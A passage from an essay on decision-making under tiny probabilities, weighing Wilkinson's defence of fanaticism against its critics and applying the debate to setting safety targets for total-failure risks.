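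Under a timid theory, which choice is better can also depend on events that the choice does not affect. If there is an upper limit to how good the universe can be, for example, saving people here may matter less because distant galaxies are already full of happy lives. Recklessness has problems too. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, and a reckless theory can rank a gamble above every one of its possible results.

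*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the reckless answer, which it calls *fanaticism*. In its example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria or to fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but he distrusts this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, mock jurors were just as likely to convict whether the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 or one in a million.

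Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must let them treat a probability slightly above zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule with this allowance would need its own margin of error, and so would the next rule, until people could ignore everything. Monton argues that a human life is too short for the results of extreme gambles to average out. Wilkinson answers that this may justify caution in one's own affairs, but how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that people should make each moral choice by considering the whole series of choices it belongs to, which favours maximizing expected value for all but the most risk-averse.

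Appealing to many decisions works well for a risk that billions of systems run every year, because bad outcomes will eventually occur if the risk is too high. But van Dantzig's doubt about relying on averages still applies to a total failure.

Wilkinson's strongest argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, affect how they rank their options today. Kosonen weakens this objection by citing a result from Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). In some cases, ignoring remote events conflicts with the rule that a gamble gets better when its possible results improve and their odds stay the same. Every theory must therefore either let remote events matter in some cases or give up that very plausible rule. Kosonen admits that ignoring small probabilities makes remote events matter even in simpler cases, which may be worse. She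 concludes that every approach requires giving up some compelling principle of rationality.

Someone setting a safety target may not have to settle this dispute, because the overall risk is seldom as small as the calculated one. In the archive example, the first-year risk is 10^-9, two million times Monton's threshold. The risk over a billion years is 0.1%, above even Buffon's threshold. Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring small probabilities does not remove the case for prioritizing the far future.

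Even if every tiny probability counts, reducing the chance that the safety argument is flawed can save more expected lives than lowering the calculated risk to 10^-22. If 10^17 future lives are at stake, as in Kent's calculation for a billion years on Earth, cutting the calculated risk of total failure from 10^-15 to 10^-22 per year would save 100 expected lives in the first year. Halving the chance that the safety argument is flawed would save 50 million.
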